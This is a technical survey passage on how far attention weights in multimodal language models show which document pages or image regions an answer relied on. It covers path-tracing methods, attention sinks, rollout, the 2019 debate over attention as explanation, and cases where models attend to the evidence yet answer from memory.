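Changing attention at particular tokens can also improve answers. In another task, the caption gave a different arrangement of two objects from the one in the photograph, and the model had to describe both. The larger LLaVA model attended mainly to the caption even when it was describing the photograph. When Gupta and colleagues increased attention to the photograph or the caption only at the first token of the matching description, the share of responses with both parts correct rose from 21.3% to 49.8%. Increasing attention to the photograph throughout the response lowered the share to 8.6%.

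### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model may write hundreds of words before it gives its answer, and its opening words often have little to do with any page. Pei and colleagues found that ordinary instruction-following models search for visual evidence at the first output token. In models trained to reason, attention at that step fluctuates and doesn't reliably fall on the evidence.

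For reasoning models, they instead read attention at the first step where the model is uncertain about the next token, which they define as the entropy of its prediction exceeding 2.0. They calculate this entropy with the same formula as attention entropy, but use the probabilities of all possible next tokens in place of the page shares. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 2.0 corresponds to a choice among about seven equally likely tokens. At most other steps, they found values between 0.0000001 and 0.1.

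The method reads page attention at the first step where the model is uncertain what to write next. For example, after "To find the margin, I should look at the", the next word could plausibly be "income", "table" or "summary". In the examples that Pei and colleagues examined, uncertain steps like this tended to be where the model searched the image for information. They use the first such step because the model has written little reasoning by then, so its attention is less likely to go to its own text.

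The VERA system then adds the text selected by its attention heads to the prompt and runs the model again. With the reasoning model GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, this raised the score on the numerical questions of DocMath from 15.7 to 29.0. Part of the gain came from adding text, since random passages of similar length raised the score to 22.0. On HotpotQA, VERA made almost no difference (39.5 to 39.6), while passages chosen by the page retriever ColPali raised the score to 43.9.

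The DocMath gain doesn't show that the first uncertain token is a better place to read attention than other tokens, because Pei and colleagues' main comparison changes where the added text comes from, not the token at which they read attention. They nevertheless regard the gain as support for the high-entropy rule.

The rule also has some gaps. It gives no reading if the model is never uncertain enough. Entropy can be high because a sentence could be phrased in many ways, even when the next token doesn't depend on evidence from the pages. And if a question needs two pages, the first uncertain step may involve only one of them.

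### When the answer comes from the model's own notes

Suppose the annual report doesn't state the operating margin. Page 7 gives revenue of 500 million and page 9 gives operating profit of 62 million. The model writes a note, "Revenue was 500 million and operating profit was 62 million", and then divides to get 12.4%. As it writes the answer, it can take both numbers from the note. Its attention to pages 7 and 9 may be close to zero at that point, even though it needed both pages to write the note.

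*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) addresses this problem in text-only models with a method called CAGE. For each generated sentence, CAGE first estimates the direct influence of every earlier sentence in the prompt and the model's output. It can do this by combining attention with gradients, or by deleting an earlier sentence and measuring the change in the generated sentence's probability. It then sets negative influences to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1.

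It then multiplies the influences along each path and adds the products. The example below treats each page as a single source. The note accounts for 0.80 of the direct influence on the answer, and the other sources share the remaining 0.20.

| Source | Influence on the note | Direct influence on the answer | Total influence on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page 2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Page 7 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.38 |
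| Page 9 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.30 |
| Question | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.26 |

Page 2 has 60% of the direct influence that comes from pages. When influence through the note is also counted, page 2's share falls to 8%, while page 7 has 51% and page 9 has 41%.

Real reasoning may contain dozens of notes that build on one another. If A is the table of direct influences, A² contains all the two-step paths, A³ all the three-step paths, and so on. Because influence runs only from earlier text to later text, the series ends, and its sum is

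A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

In one test, Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and checked whether each relevant sentence received a reasonable share of the influence. CAGE improved this measure in 17 of 20 combinations of model and base method, by 40% on average. In another test, they deleted prompt sentences in order from highest score to lowest and measured how quickly the original output became improbable. CAGE did better than direct influence alone in all 80 comparisons in the main results.

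The starting estimates still matter a lot. On questions that require several facts, direct influences estimated from attention and gradients scored 0.383 on the deletion test for Qwen 3 8B, where lower is better. Following the indirect paths improved this to 0.369. Direct influences estimated by deleting sentences scored 0.305 even without the indirect paths. A deletion test favors a method that works by deletion, but the comparison suggests tracing paths can't make up for poor estimates of the individual steps.

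### Tracing the reasoning back to an image

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same summation to individual tokens in multimodal models. For each pair of tokens, its method, VTRACE, uses the attention weight and also measures how closely the content that the earlier token passes on matches the change that attention makes to the later token's vector. It first subtracts the average content of image tokens or text tokens, so that content common to all patches doesn't count as evidence from any one of them.

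After summing the paths, VTRACE hides the image, the text and then both to measure how much each contributes to the response. It uses the results to put image and text scores on a common scale, which doesn't change the ranking of the image patches.

One of the paper's examples shows why the indirect paths matter. The model's reasoning about a photograph of an officer includes the words "wearing" and "badge", which carry information from the officer's cap. The cap ranks 164th of 176 image patches by direct influence, 51st by the strongest path alone, and 2nd by the sum of all the paths.

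Yuan and colleagues also measured how much of the influence on an answer came from the image. The image's share was 0.7% when they counted only direct influence, 1.6% with paths of up to two steps, 6.2% with up to eight steps and 8.5% with all paths. Before they added up the paths, 58% of the influence on a typical generated token came from the 20 tokens just before it. A page score that uses only the final answer's attention would have the same problem, because that attention would go mostly to nearby tokens, and most of those are the model's own reasoning.

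To test the scores, they blurred the image and restored its patches from the highest score to the lowest, measuring how quickly the original response became probable again. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better, VTRACE scored 0.631 with Qwen3-VL-8B, and 0.578 without the indirect paths. When they ranked image and text tokens together, removing the indirect paths lowered the score from 0.610 to 0.470. VTRACE also did better on average than the best of seven other methods across six sets of visual reasoning questions.

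These scores concern the probability of the whole response, including the reasoning, so they don't isolate the patches that mattered for the final answer. The tests used single images, and Yuan and colleagues list questions about several images and long inputs as future work. The method needed 31 gigabytes of memory for about 3,000 tokens. The annual report has three times that many tokens in its images alone, and the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the input length.

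Multiplying along paths also assumes that anything drawn from a note depends on the note's sources in the same proportions. If a one-sentence note gives revenue from page 7 and the number of employees from page 12, and the answer uses only the revenue, CAGE still credits page 12 because it treats the sentence as one unit. VTRACE can follow the two numbers separately, since they are different tokens. But it missed part of the relevant image in one of the paper's examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest this can happen when the written reasoning doesn't clearly reflect what the model saw.

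## Why a large weight need not mean a large influence

Even at the right token, a page with a large attention weight may add little to the answer. The weight may multiply a very short vector, or fall on a token that draws attention whatever the question. The token's content may also have come from another page, and later layers may undo its effect. Researchers have at least partial corrections for these problems. In 2019 they also argued about whether attention weights can explain a model's output at all.

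### The length of what a token passes on

An attention head's output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose a token on page 2 has a weight of 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.1, while a token on page 7 has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2. The page 2 token adds a vector of length 0.05 to the output, and the page 7 token adds one of length 0.2, which is four times as long even though that token's weight is a fifth as large.

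Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring this product. They write a head's output for token i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and xⱼ is the vector of the token attended to. The function f applies the value matrix and then a second learned matrix, which converts the result back to the size of the model's token vectors. Their score for each token is ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, the length of the weighted vector.

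In BERT, an earlier text model, the head with the most variation had a longest f(x) vector 13 times as long as its shortest. In an average head, the lengths typically varied by about 22% of their mean. The separator token that ends each passage tended to combine large weights with short vectors (rank correlation −0.69), so it contributed little. For ordinary words, weight and length were almost unrelated (−0.06). Rarer words had longer vectors (0.75) but hardly any more weight (0.06), so BERT seems to reduce the influence of common words through shorter vectors rather than smaller weights.

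A translation experiment checked both measures against human judgement. The researchers trained German-to-English models and matched each English word to the German word with the largest attention weight or the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using vector lengths. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%, so the choice of layer mattered much more than the choice of measure.

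Adding up lengths over a whole page can overstate its contribution, because vectors can cancel. If two patches contribute (3, 0) and (−3, 0), their lengths add up to 6 but together they contribute nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues combine heads by adding the vectors before measuring the length. The same approach gives a score for page i:

‖Σₕ Σᵥ Aₕ(g, v) fₕ(xᵥ)‖, where v runs over the image tokens of page i

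For one generated token this needs little extra computation, because the model has already stored every token's value vectors.

The vector's length still doesn't show whether a page's contribution points in a similar direction to the rest of the layer's attention output. VTRACE, the method by Yuan and colleagues, accounts for direction, so a long vector at right angles to the layer's total attention output scores zero.

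### Attention sinks among image tokens

An attention head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token is useful to it. In BERT, the head can then put its weight on the separator token, which adds almost nothing to the head's output because its value vector is short.

*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports attention sinks among the image tokens of multimodal models. In LLaVA-1.5, the same few patches received heavy attention whether the model was processing "knife" or "cup", and most of these patches were in the background.

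The sinks can be detected without a question or evidence labels. Their vectors have extreme values in the same few dimensions as the sinks of the underlying text model. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5, these are dimensions 1415 and 2533. Kang and colleagues divide the value in each of these dimensions by the root mean square of the whole vector, and class the token as a sink if the absolute value of either result is at least 20.

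Performance barely changed when the text tokens could no longer attend to the image sinks. It fell significantly when the same number of randomly chosen image tokens were blocked instead. The sinks' weighted vectors were also much shorter than those of other image tokens.

A page score could therefore leave out the sinks. Suppose a nearly blank page 12 receives 0.25 of the attention, of which 0.22 falls on one sink, while page 7 receives 0.15 and has no sinks. Page 12 has the higher raw total, but only 0.03 without the sink. The relevant dimensions depend on the underlying language model, so they have to be identified for each model family. The benchmarks consisted mainly of questions about single images, so the effect on long documents remains to be measured.

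The weight on a sink may still be useful to the model. Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the attention on sinks, including text sinks, to other image tokens. Doing this only in heads that already attended to image content raised LLaVA-1.5's score on VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs, from 50.0 to 53.7. When they did it in every head, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero on three benchmarks. One explanation is that attending to a sink lets many heads add nothing to the model's vectors, and moving that attention to image tokens makes them add content the model can't use.

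### Subtracting or dividing out the bias

Certain positions in the input can also attract attention regardless of the question. To correct for this, Li and colleagues subtract the attention from a second run with the question "N/A", as Tran and colleagues did for text passages:

Sₕ(calibrated) = Sₕ(question) − Sₕ("N/A")

Here Sₕ is the score for detecting retrieval heads, based on head h's attention to the evidence. The document stays the same in both runs. Replacing the evidence with page i turns this into a correction for page scores. In this invented example, the last row shows division, an alternative correction:

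| | Page 1 | Page 7 | Page 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention with the real question | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Attention with "N/A" | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Ratio | 1.1 | 4.0 | 1.1 |

Page 1 receives the most attention, but it received nearly all of that attention before the model was given a real question. Page 7 receives the most after either correction.

A difference is negative when "N/A" draws more attention to a page than the question does. Li and colleagues set negative scores to zero when they measure how concentrated the scores are, and page shares would need a similar rule. They also tried other uninformative prompts and found that the wording had little effect on the ranking of heads.

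*Attention Grounded Enhancement for Visual Document Retrieval* uses division in one version of its method, AGREE. It computes the attention from the last input token to each patch of a page, once with the question and once with the instruction "Write a general description of the image", and divides the first by the second:

A(v) = A(v, question) / A(v, description)

If a token's position adds a fixed amount b to its score before the softmax, it multiplies the token's weight by eᵇ in both runs. Dividing one run's weight by the other's cancels this factor, but subtracting them does not, which is a reason to prefer division.

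However, division exaggerates tiny weights. A page whose attention rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 10 and would outrank page 7 in the table, although the model hardly attends to it. A general description also draws on titles, headings and large charts, so dividing by the attention from the description prompt lowers the scores of those parts even when the question is about them.

The final version of AGREE uses undivided attention from the question's own tokens, which matched the regions marked by human annotators better. On a benchmark of difficult questions, a page retriever trained with these attention maps from a 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.8 out of 100 for its top result. The score was 57.1 with divided attention from the last token and 54.8 with no attention maps. The first two versions differ in both the tokens used and the division, so the comparison doesn't show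 whether the division itself helped.

Both corrections remove only attention that is present without the question. If page 6 has a table of 2022 margins, the words "operating margin" in the question will draw attention to it, and neither the subtraction nor the division will remove that attention.

### Content that has moved between pages

Suppose page 9 of the annual report discusses a number that appears only in a table on page 3. During prefill, a patch on page 9 may incorporate that number through attention to page 3. The answer's tokens may later get the number by attending to the patch on page 9. The page score then counts that attention toward page 9, although the answer would change if page 3 were blank.

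Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace such content back to the input. A layer adds its attention output to each token's existing vector, so part of the old content remains. Rollout represents this by averaging the layer's attention weights with the identity matrix I, which stands for each token keeping its own content:

Ãₗ = ½Aₗ + ½I

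Here Aₗ is the table of attention weights in layer l, averaged over its heads. Multiplying these matrices through all L layers gives

R = Ã_L … Ã₂Ã₁

The answer token's row of R estimates how much of its content came from each input token.

A hypothetical model has two layers and one token per page. In the first layer, page 9's token gives 0.6 of its attention to page 3's token and 0.4 to itself, while the answer token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the answer token gives 0.8 of its attention to page 9's token, 0.1 to page 3's and 0.1 to itself.

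| | Page 3 | Page 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from the answer in layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Share of page attention | 11% | 89% |
| Rollout | 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.17 | 0.40 × 0.7 = 0.28 |
| Share of page rollout | 38% | 62% |

After averaging with the identity matrix, the answer takes 0.40 from page 9, and 0.3 of what page 9 holds came from page 3. Page 3's share therefore rises from 11% to 38%.

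Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer text model that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the final layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. For raw attention, the correlation was 0.69 in the first layer but only −0.11 to 0.20 in the next four. This fits the mixing explanation, since in the first layer each vector still represents its own word.

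The improvement was much smaller in a model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, where the correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.09 to 0.13. Gradients estimate how a small change in each input would affect the output.

Rollout needs adjusting for models that generate text, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If three one-token pages are followed by an answer token, and every token divides its attention equally among the tokens it can attend to, no page is favored. Yet after two layers of rollout, the pages have shares of 42%, 32% and 26%, and after 36 layers, page 1 has more than 99.9%. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias and recommend first normalizing for the number of tokens that each position can attend to.

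Rollout also ignores the lengths and directions of the vectors and assumes every layer keeps exactly half of the old content. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore interprets "influence" in a rollout as the flow defined by the calculation, not the exact changes in the model's vectors. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that, in an image classifier, rollout gives the same map whichever class scores highest. For a document, rollout can't show whether a page's content supported or counted against "12.4%".

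Yuan and colleagues compared rollout with VTRACE on Qwen3-VL-8B. In their test of restoring blurred patches, rollout scored 0.539 on MMStar, a set of questions about images, and VTRACE scored 0.600.

### What later layers do with the content

After attention, a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately and adds the result to that vector. Later layers add more, and any of these additions can cancel what an attention head added.

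Suppose the model attends to the 2022 table on page 6, which gives a margin of 11.8%, and this raises the score of "11" as the next token by 3. A later feed-forward block lowers the score by 3 because the year doesn't match the question. Page 6 then has a large weight and contributes a long vector, but its net effect on the answer is zero. Blanking the page would remove both steps and leave the answer unchanged.

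None of the corrections above would detect this. Kobayashi and colleagues measure contributions to the output of attention and leave the rest of the model to future work. VTRACE compares each token's contribution with the attention output of the same layer, so it doesn't directly measure what later blocks do with that contribution.

The gradient of the answer's probability with respect to an attention weight takes later layers into account. It estimates how much that probability would change if the weight changed slightly. If a weight is large but its gradient is near zero, the content it falls on may not matter to the answer. But the gradient may poorly predict the effect of blanking a page, because that is a large change.

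### The dispute over attention as explanation

Many text classifiers of the late 2010s had a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which processes text word by word and carries information forward. Researchers often displayed the attention weights as a heatmap and presented the highlighted words as the reason for the model's decision.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: gradients, and the change in the output when the word is left out. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For movie reviews, τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients, and about 0.30 between attention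 and leaving words out. The two other measures generally agreed with each other better than with attention.

They then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output, even when one word had a very large weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. They argued that a heatmap can't be the explanation for a prediction if weights with a contradictory heatmap produce the same prediction.

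In some cases, changing the weights did change the output. One was detecting diabetes in hospital records, probably because a few words were enough to identify the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that gradients aren't a perfect standard and that one decision may have several valid explanations.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Removing the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but it seldom changed the decision. On one dataset, where the classifier sorted questions by topic, the decision changed in about 9% of cases.

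Serrano and Smith next removed weights in order, from the highest-ranked down, until the decision changed. If attention ranks importance well, the decision should change after few removals. Ranking by gradient often required fewer removals than ranking by attention. In every model with a component that mixed information between words, gradients required fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as attention did. In models without that component, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy and fallible guide to importance.

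Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. Such weights are easy to find when a model reduces 179 words to a single score.

They proposed four tests:

- They trained models with equal weights on every word. On two news datasets this hardly lowered the F1 score (0.964 to 0.960 on one of them), so attention was unnecessary there and those datasets couldn't settle the question.
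- They trained the same model from eight random starting points. For records without diabetes, the attention already varied a lot between runs, which made the altered weights less remarkable.
- They trained a whole new model to copy the original's predictions while using different attention. This was possible, but the attention could not differ as much as when each text had its own weights.
- They gave various sets of weights to a simple model that looks at each word in isolation, to see which weights helped it.

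The F1 scores from the last test show that the original attention contained useful information:

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.700 |

On another medical dataset, the weights from the model trained to differ worked as well as the original ones.

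Wiegreffe and Pinter also distinguished plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which describe how the model reached its output. Several explanations can be plausible, so finding a second one doesn't refute the first. They agreed that alternative weights are a reason for caution about faithfulness. For a document model, citing a page that supports the answer is a plausible explanation, but it is faithful only if the model relied on that page.

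*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side of the argument. Naim and Asher (2024) argued in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* that the formal arguments against attention were wrong. They isolated the part of the attention weights that affects a layer's output, which they called efficient attention, and reported that it has a causal role in predictions that depend on context.

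### What carries over to document models

The objection about mixing is stronger today. In 2019, attention matched importance best in models that hardly mixed information between words. Current document models mix information in dozens of layers before they write the answer.

The altered-weights experiments are harder to apply to current models. They changed the only attention layer in a small model, just before its output. Changing an early attention layer in a current model also changes the inputs to every later layer. Many of the 2019 tasks had only two possible outputs and evidence spread over many words, whereas "12.4%" is one of a vast number of possible answers and may depend on a single table cell. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that shuffling the weights made it hard to preserve the answers in the most open-ended task, which asked questions about news articles.

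Recent experiments also address whether models need their attention weights at all. Models trained with equal attention weights in a 2019 test sometimes lost almost no performance. In current models, Sun and colleagues found that masking the heads that attend most to the evidence significantly reduced performance, while masking the lowest-ranked heads had little effect. The comparison is imperfect because the 2019 models could adapt to equal weights during training, while the current models had no chance to adapt to the masking. But it suggests that current models depend heavily on the attention of certain heads.

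The work on image sinks strengthens the case against reading individual weights as measures of influence. The 2019 critics had to construct their misleading heatmaps, so their opponents could reply that no real model would produce them. Kang and colleagues found that a trained model assigns large weights to some tokens on its own, and that cutting off those tokens makes almost no difference.

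## Attending to the right page and still answering wrongly

In two studies, models attended to the evidence almost as strongly when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly. Attention can still be a good guide to reliance in such cases, because a model that misreads 12.4% on page 7 as 12.1% has still taken its answer from that page. Attention is misleading when the model attends to a page but takes its answer from another source, such as its memory of its training data.

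### Attention to the evidence in right and wrong answers

Some systems turn long texts into page images, because an image can need only a third as many tokens as the text it shows. In *Magnifying What Matters*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how four open-weight models read such pages: Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Glyph, a version of the GLM model trained further on rendered text. Their main analysis uses questions from HotpotQA. Each page held the two passages needed to answer the question and eight irrelevant ones.

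Because the researchers rendered the pages with their own software, they knew where every word was. They labeled an image patch as evidence if it overlapped any text the dataset marks as supporting the answer. They averaged the attention from the last input token over the heads in each layer. Their relative attention score is the average weight on a group of patches as a percentage of the average on all patches, so 100% means no preference. Even when a group has a high score, most of the attention can be on other patches.

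In the first half of the layers, evidence and other patches both scored about 100%. Attention to the evidence rose sharply from the middle layers and stayed high until the last layer. When the models answered wrongly, it followed the same pattern and was only slightly lower. The gap was clearest in the two GLM models. Zeng and colleagues call this pattern "localization without utilization".

They also measured how well attention ranks the patches, using NDCG. An evidence patch at rank r earns 1/log₂(r + 1), and the total is divided by the highest possible total, so a perfect ranking scores 1. For Qwen3-VL-8B on HotpotQA, attention averaged over the upper half of the layers scored 0.709, compared with 0.634 for the lower half. A random ranking would score about 0.5 if a tenth of the 268 patches held evidence, so 0.634 is closer to chance than it looks. In GLM-4.1V, the upper half scored only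 slightly higher than the lower half, at 0.636 compared with 0.610.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, had already found a similar pattern in images where people had boxed the evidence. Early layers attended mostly to the question text. Deeper layers attended more to the patches inside the boxes than to the rest of the image, whether or not the answer was right. In one example, the model attended to the right place but wrongly connected "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in training data. In another, it refused to answer although the evidence was there.

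These averages don't show how many wrong answers came with strong attention to the evidence, because they could combine cases where the model found the evidence with cases where it didn't. In HotpotQA, a model can also have a high evidence score if it attends strongly to one of the two necessary passages but misses the other. Zeng and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it contained the reference wording, so they may have counted some correct answers as wrong, which would make the two groups look more alike.

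The difference between right and wrong answers is clearer in selected heads. For six models, *Look at Where You Think* (2026) took the five heads best at locating evidence and measured how much of their image attention fell inside the evidence box. In all six, the share was higher for correct direct answers than for wrong ones. In another model, Qwen3.5-4B, the attention of four such heads at the end of the question predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.66 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77). This is better than the near-chance results for attention entropy, but the test included only 29 wrong answers. An AUROC of 0.66 also means that a right answer ranks above a wrong one only about two times in three, so the measure would miss many errors.

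When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the difference disappeared. The share of its attention on the evidence fell from 0.71 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.59 at the answer, and it fell the same way whether the answer was right or wrong.

### Enlarging the evidence

Zeng and colleagues next tested whether a failing model could use the evidence if it were easier to see. They redrew the pages for 1,000 HotpotQA questions with the true evidence in type 1.5 times the normal size and the other text unchanged, then asked Qwen3-VL-8B the questions again.

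| | Right after enlargement | Wrong after enlargement |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 26.0% | 5.5% |
| Wrong before | 21.9% | 46.6% |

Accuracy rose from 31.5% to 47.9%. Nearly a third of the wrong answers became right, while about one in six of the right answers became wrong. (The paper's text gives 21.9% as a share of the wrong answers, but its table gives it as a share of all 1,000 questions.)

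Zeng and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is largely in using the evidence rather than finding it. However, enlarging the evidence makes it stand out as well as easier to read, so it also helps a model that had failed to find it. The paper does not compare the model's attention between questions that enlargement fixed and questions it didn't, so some of the 21.9% may have been cases where the model failed to find the evidence.

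The other text on the page evidently causes much of the trouble. With only the two necessary passages on the page, Qwen3-VL-8B had an F1 score of 67.0. Adding eight irrelevant passages lowered it to 39.4, and adding 64 lowered it to 30.7. Small type alone should not have caused these drops. In one of the paper's examples, from a long conversation, the model was asked about James's 2021 trip and answered "Japan," the destination of John's later trip. Enlarging selected text corrected the answer to "Italy."

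Text size also seems to matter. Zeng and colleagues tested two versions of Liu and colleagues' highlighting method, both of which leave the type at its normal size. Brightening the text that the model attended to raised the HotpotQA score from 39.7 to 40.5, and increasing its contrast raised it to 41.6. Enlarging such text raised it to 46.9. Brightness may be a weak signal on a page that is already mostly white, but the comparison suggests that enlarging text helps more than highlighting it.

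### Using attention to choose what to enlarge

The enlargement experiment depended on the dataset's evidence labels. AGAR, short for attention-guided adaptive rendering, uses the model's own attention instead:

1. The model reads the page and question once, and the method records attention from the last input token.
2. The method averages this attention over all heads in the upper half of the layers and selects the patches with the most. It takes eight patches from a single page, or about 2% of the patches in a longer document.
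3. It redraws the words in those patches 1.5 times as large.
4. The model answers from the new page, and the method discards its first output.

For comparison, the researchers enlarged randomly chosen patches, and also enlarged all the text slightly so that the page took about as many tokens as it did under AGAR. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Questions | Original pages | Random patches enlarged | All text enlarged | AGAR |
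|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one page | 39.7 | 41.8 | 41.4 | 46.9 |
| HotpotQA, several pages | 39.8 | 40.8 | 39.8 | 44.3 |
| MuSiQue, several pages | 17.2 | 17.6 | 16.9 | 22.1 |
| Qasper, several pages | 29.5 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 34.2 |

On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions need several facts, enlarging the text with the most attention helped much more than the alternatives, so high attention evidently marked text that could improve the answer. On Qasper, enlarging random patches produced nearly all of the gain. Each of the multi-page sets has only 200 questions, so differences of a point or two on those sets mean little.

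This is some evidence that attention can guide us to useful content. It shows that the selected text can affect the answer when enlarged, but it doesn't show that the model's original answer depended on that text.

Liu and colleagues' method works on ordinary images. They first use 100 labeled examples to find the 10% of layers whose attention best separates evidence patches from the rest. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, these are three layers with an average AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.80 over all layers. For a new image, the method averages attention in these layers, smooths out isolated peaks, and darkens areas that receive little attention. The model then answers from the altered image.

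Across eight models and four sets of questions about text in images, this raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 5.67 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the score rose from 73.4% to 76.2% on DocVQA, which uses scanned documents, and from 58.6% to 64.4% on InfoVQA, which uses infographics.

Two details weaken the conclusion that models had already found the evidence and needed help to use it. Extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models took too much memory, so Liu and colleagues highlighted those models' images using attention from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The gains in those four models, including the largest gain of 11.1 points, therefore don't show where those models had attended. The prompt used with highlighted images also differed, with an instruction to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region. Exact-match scoring rewards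 copying, so that instruction could have raised the score without any highlighting. A separate prompt to focus on relevant evidence hardly helped, but it did not restrict the model to words from the picture.

### When memory overrides the image

A model may also attend to the right place but answer from what it learned in training instead of from the image. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this with altered pictures of familiar things, such as an Audi logo with five circles instead of four, or a puma with five legs. They asked neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal had. Five leading models of early 2025 answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but only 17.05% of the questions about the altered ones. In 75.70% of cases, they gave the answer that was correct for the unaltered picture. GPT-5, tested later, reached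 30.72%, and stronger models have appeared since.

Poor image quality doesn't explain the failures. Accuracy rose only from 15.4% to 18.3% when the longer side of an image increased from 384 to 1,152 pixels. In a separate test with 78 people, those who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time.

The researchers plotted the attention of the answer token in the last layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The heatmap showed strong attention to all five circles of the altered Audi logo, but the model answered "4". Heatmaps of altered flags and animals showed the same mismatch. These are individual examples from one model, so they don't show how often this happens. It is also unclear from the description whether the weights come from the step that produced the number or the step after it.

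A further experiment tested whether the extra leg was present in a model's internal vectors. The researchers trained a simple classifier on vectors from LLaVA-OneVision, a small open-weight model, to distinguish four-legged from five-legged animals. It was right 95.26% of the time with vectors from the vision encoder and 89.08% with vectors from the last layer of the language model. The complete model scored 49.71%, no better than guessing, and answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

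The information needed to tell the pictures apart had therefore reached the last layer, but the model did not use it in its answer. The classifier may have had an easier task than counting, though, because it could have learned to detect traces of editing if an image generator had added the fifth leg to a four-legged picture, as in the main benchmark. Memory also doesn't fully explain the model's errors, since the model scored just 65.52% when it had to tell four plain rectangles from five, a task with no familiar answer to recall.

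Naming the subject made the bias worse. Writing a name such as "Adidas" above the picture lowered the five models' average accuracy from 17.05% to 12.56%. Removing the background raised it to 38.14%. A company's annual report usually has the company's name on many of its pages. If a model has learned that company's usual profit margin, the name could lead it to give that figure even when the table shows a different one.

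In that case, the model relies on page 7 to identify the company but takes the number from memory. Blanking the whole page might change the answer and wrongly suggest that the number came from the table. Changing only the number on the page would show whether the model read it there or recalled it.

### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose page 7 gives revenue of 500 million and operating profit of 62 million, so the margin is 12.4%. The model attends strongly to page 7 but answers incorrectly. The last column shows what would happen if someone changed the profit on the page to 80 million.

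| What went wrong | Wrong answer | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|
| The model read 62 as 52 | 10.4% | Probably changes |
| It read both numbers but divided profit by costs (438 million) | 14.2% | Changes |
| It recalled an old margin from training | 11.8% | Stays at 11.8% |

The page attention share for page 7 could be 60% in all three cases. When the model misreads the number or divides by the wrong one, the share correctly indicates that the model relied on page 7, even though the answer is wrong. When the model recalls an old margin, the share is misleading about where the number came from, but it is still useful to someone checking the answer, who would open page 7 and find that 11.8% does not match.

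A model that has memorized 12.4% can attend to the right page and answer correctly without relying on that page. Zeng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues compare attention in right and wrong answers, which tests whether finding the evidence is enough for a correct answer but can't establish whether attention shows reliance.

The altered pictures are more informative because each has a known memorized answer. A model that misreads them should give a variety of wrong numbers, while one that relies on memory should give the familiar number. The high share of familiar answers in the tests by Vo, Dang and colleagues suggests that the models relied on memory, as does the small effect of resolution.

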